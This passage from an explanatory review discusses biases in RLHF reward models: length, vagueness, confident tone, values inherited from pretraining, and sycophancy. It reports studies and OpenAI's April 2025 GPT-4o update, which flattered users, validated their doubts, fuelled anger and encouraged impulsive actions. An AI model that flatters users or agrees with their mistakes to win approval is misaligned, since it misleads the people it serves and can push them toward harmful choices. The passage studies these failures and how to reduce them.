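Wang and colleagues also found that the model's choices correlated more strongly with answer length than the voters' choices did, and they conclude that the model relied on length too much. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because votes contain noise that a model's ranking doesn't. If 60% of voters chose the longer answer in every pair, the correlation between votes and length would be 0.2. A reward model that fitted those votes perfectly would always rank the longer answer first, so its correlation would be 1.

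The model's correlation with length fell as the data grew, which is better evidence of a fitting error. From very early in training, the model predicted the winner 82% of the time when the longer answer had won the vote, but when the shorter one had won, accuracy started at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. The model had learned a shortcut that worked for most pairs, and more data gradually corrected it.

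*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' judgments of answers with people's. A language model rewrote ordinary answers to make them longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and four public reward models scored the same pairs. All four models were trained on a collection of preference data called Skywork.

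These features had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices but +0.36 with a reward model's. Random noise in people's choices could weaken a correlation but wouldn't normally reverse it, so at least some of the error didn't come from these people's tastes. The reward models also disagreed with the majority of the three judges on 39.4% of pairs, but this figure overstates the error. If people split 60–40 on every pair, a majority of three would pick the less popular answer 35% of the time, so a reward model that always picked the more popular answer would still disagree with the majority that often.

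The source of the error depends on the feature. When only one of two answers in a sample of the training data had a list, the labels favoured it 65.5% of the time. The judges in the experiment also liked lists, and the reward models mostly matched their preferences, so if lists are overused, the error is in the labels. However, the reward models favoured vague answers far more often than people did, and little in the training labels explains this. Jargon is in between, since the training labels favoured it slightly (54.4%) and the reward models favoured it much more.

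Length bias comes partly from the labels. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that longer answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in preference datasets, and that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight skew. A preference for length isn't always a mistake, though. The paper describes two methods that weakened the link between reward and length, but both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

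Some newer reward models are biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school maths questions. Each model compared an incorrect answer with a correct one that was either short (171 words on average) or padded (477 words on average). An older model picked the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, picked it less often when it was padded. Changing which comparisons went into the data had reversed the bias, which suggests that the choice of comparisons matters at least as much as their number.

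### Confident tone

Fein and colleagues also added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to some answers. An ideal reward model would prefer a wrong answer with this warning to the same answer without it, but all five reward models preferred the answer without it. When the correct answer included the warning, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

The audit shows that this bias can be largely separated from the rest of the reward. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal activations that distinguished hesitant answers from direct ones, and removed it. The models then penalised hesitation less, while their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The researchers needed no new preference labels for this, but they had to know which bias to look for. They didn't examine the original labels, so the audit doesn't show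 where the bias came from.

### Agreement with the user

The evidence that human labels cause these errors is strongest for sycophancy, which includes agreeing with a user who is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. People sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and reward models sometimes gave such an answer the higher score.

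Even with unlimited data, a reward model would reproduce raters' preference for answers that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues describe sycophancy as a property of people's preferences, not a failure of reward modelling, and their covariance formula predicts how far optimisation amplifies sycophancy. They suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive, or may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, the bias should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, a conjecture they haven't tested.

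*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can lead raters to make the same errors, so keeping only the labels that several raters agree on may not remove those errors.

Fitting also contributes to these errors. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model got right, then added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. The table shows how often each model then favoured agreeing with the user.

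| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |

The three Skywork models went through the same training process but started from different language models, so biased labels alone can't explain why one agreed with wrong suggestions 24% of the time and another 43%. Removing a direction from the activations didn't work here, because it either also reduced agreement with users who were right or had other drawbacks.

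Bharadwaj and colleagues found no such excess in their reward models, which chose flattering answers about as often as people did, roughly half the time. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose them 75% to 85% of the time. The questions in the test expressed an opinion, and the flattering answers were openly gushing. People may recognize such flattery more easily than a well-argued mistake.

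Reward models aren't the only possible source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. The tendency to drop an answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every version after it. Post-training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of preference labels.

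### What reward models inherit from pretraining

Two reward models trained on the same labels can still give different scores. Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Gemma favoured "Love" and those built on Llama favoured "Freedom". They then tested whether more preference data would remove the difference. They trained pairs of reward models, one from a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and one from a Llama model with 3 billion, with the same settings and the same data, which ranged from 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons. They compared how highly each model ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends".

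In a run with 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stayed about the same. Across runs, more data reduced the final gap, but mitigating it took about 100,000 comparisons or more. The source of the comparisons made little difference.

Other gaps were more persistent. A reward model built on Qwen, which favoured relationship words even more than Gemma's did, still differed from the other two after about 100,000 comparisons. In the run with 77,000 comparisons, its gap didn't narrow and may have widened. Christian and colleagues also found a striking gap between Gemma and Llama reward models that another group had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. That group had used a method designed to preserve the original language model's abilities, which may have preserved its values too.

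Both models in each pair were trained on the same labels, so label error can't explain the gaps between them. The gaps probably arise because the training data covers such questions poorly. More comparisons of the usual kind may add little information about these questions, so a gap can last a long time without being permanent. The experiment has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show which model is wrong.

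### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The GPT-4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

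OpenAI's automated tests had looked good before release, and a small group of trial users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response. Asking more users would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown that approval was the wrong thing to measure. Thumbs ratings also come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy.

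The case shows that a large developer can train on real users' approval, check the result against more approval, and still release a model that it soon judges to be worse. It doesn't show what would happen with unlimited data. OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and its explanation is an early assessment. OpenAI didn't compare smaller and larger amounts of feedback, or report whether the new signal accurately represented users' ratings. OpenAI also chose the weight on each signal, and no amount of rating data would have set it correctly.

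### Better data, clearer instructions and checkable answers

Some errors shrink when developers change the data instead of adding more of the same. Wang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model separately on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. Its score on a general benchmark was 84.4% with StackExchange, 77.0% with Reddit and 69.0% with Quora.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which the preferred answer beat a rejected answer that they had rewritten to be longer, vaguer or otherwise worse. The reward models' disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5% on average. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, the features on which the models had differed most from people. It fell by only 3.4 points for length, and rose by about 4 or 5 points for lists and flattery, which the models hadn't originally favoured more than people did. The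 extra data helped most where the models had fitted people's preferences poorly, but it also added new information, because it included the researchers' own judgement that these features are bad.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) changed the training objective instead. Sycophantic examples in the data made a standard Bradley–Terry reward model less accurate, and an objective designed to ignore the bias reduced the drop in accuracy. As with the added comparisons, someone has to specify the bias first.

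Written criteria can greatly reduce how much data a reward model needs. In *CDRRM* (2026), one model writes criteria for each comparison and another uses them to judge it. The first reached an average score of 85.6 with 1,000 training examples and only 86.0 with 12,000. The second stopped improving after about 3,000 examples, though the researchers tried up to 20,000. More data of the same kind evidently wouldn't have removed the remaining errors.

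Clear instructions to the labeller don't guarantee unbiased labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had a Gemma model choose between answers, guided by Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward that was a weighted sum of scores for named behaviours, and the weight on sycophancy was positive. Because the weights were visible, they could see the error and fit a second version in which undesirable behaviours couldn't have positive weights. This constraint overrides the labels, but it can be applied only to behaviours that someone has thought to name.

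On checkable tasks, a program judges the answers, which avoids biased labels altogether. Shapira and colleagues note that if the reward still favours bad answers on these tasks, this suggests a fault in the check. Developers can fix that by correcting the check, without collecting more preferences.
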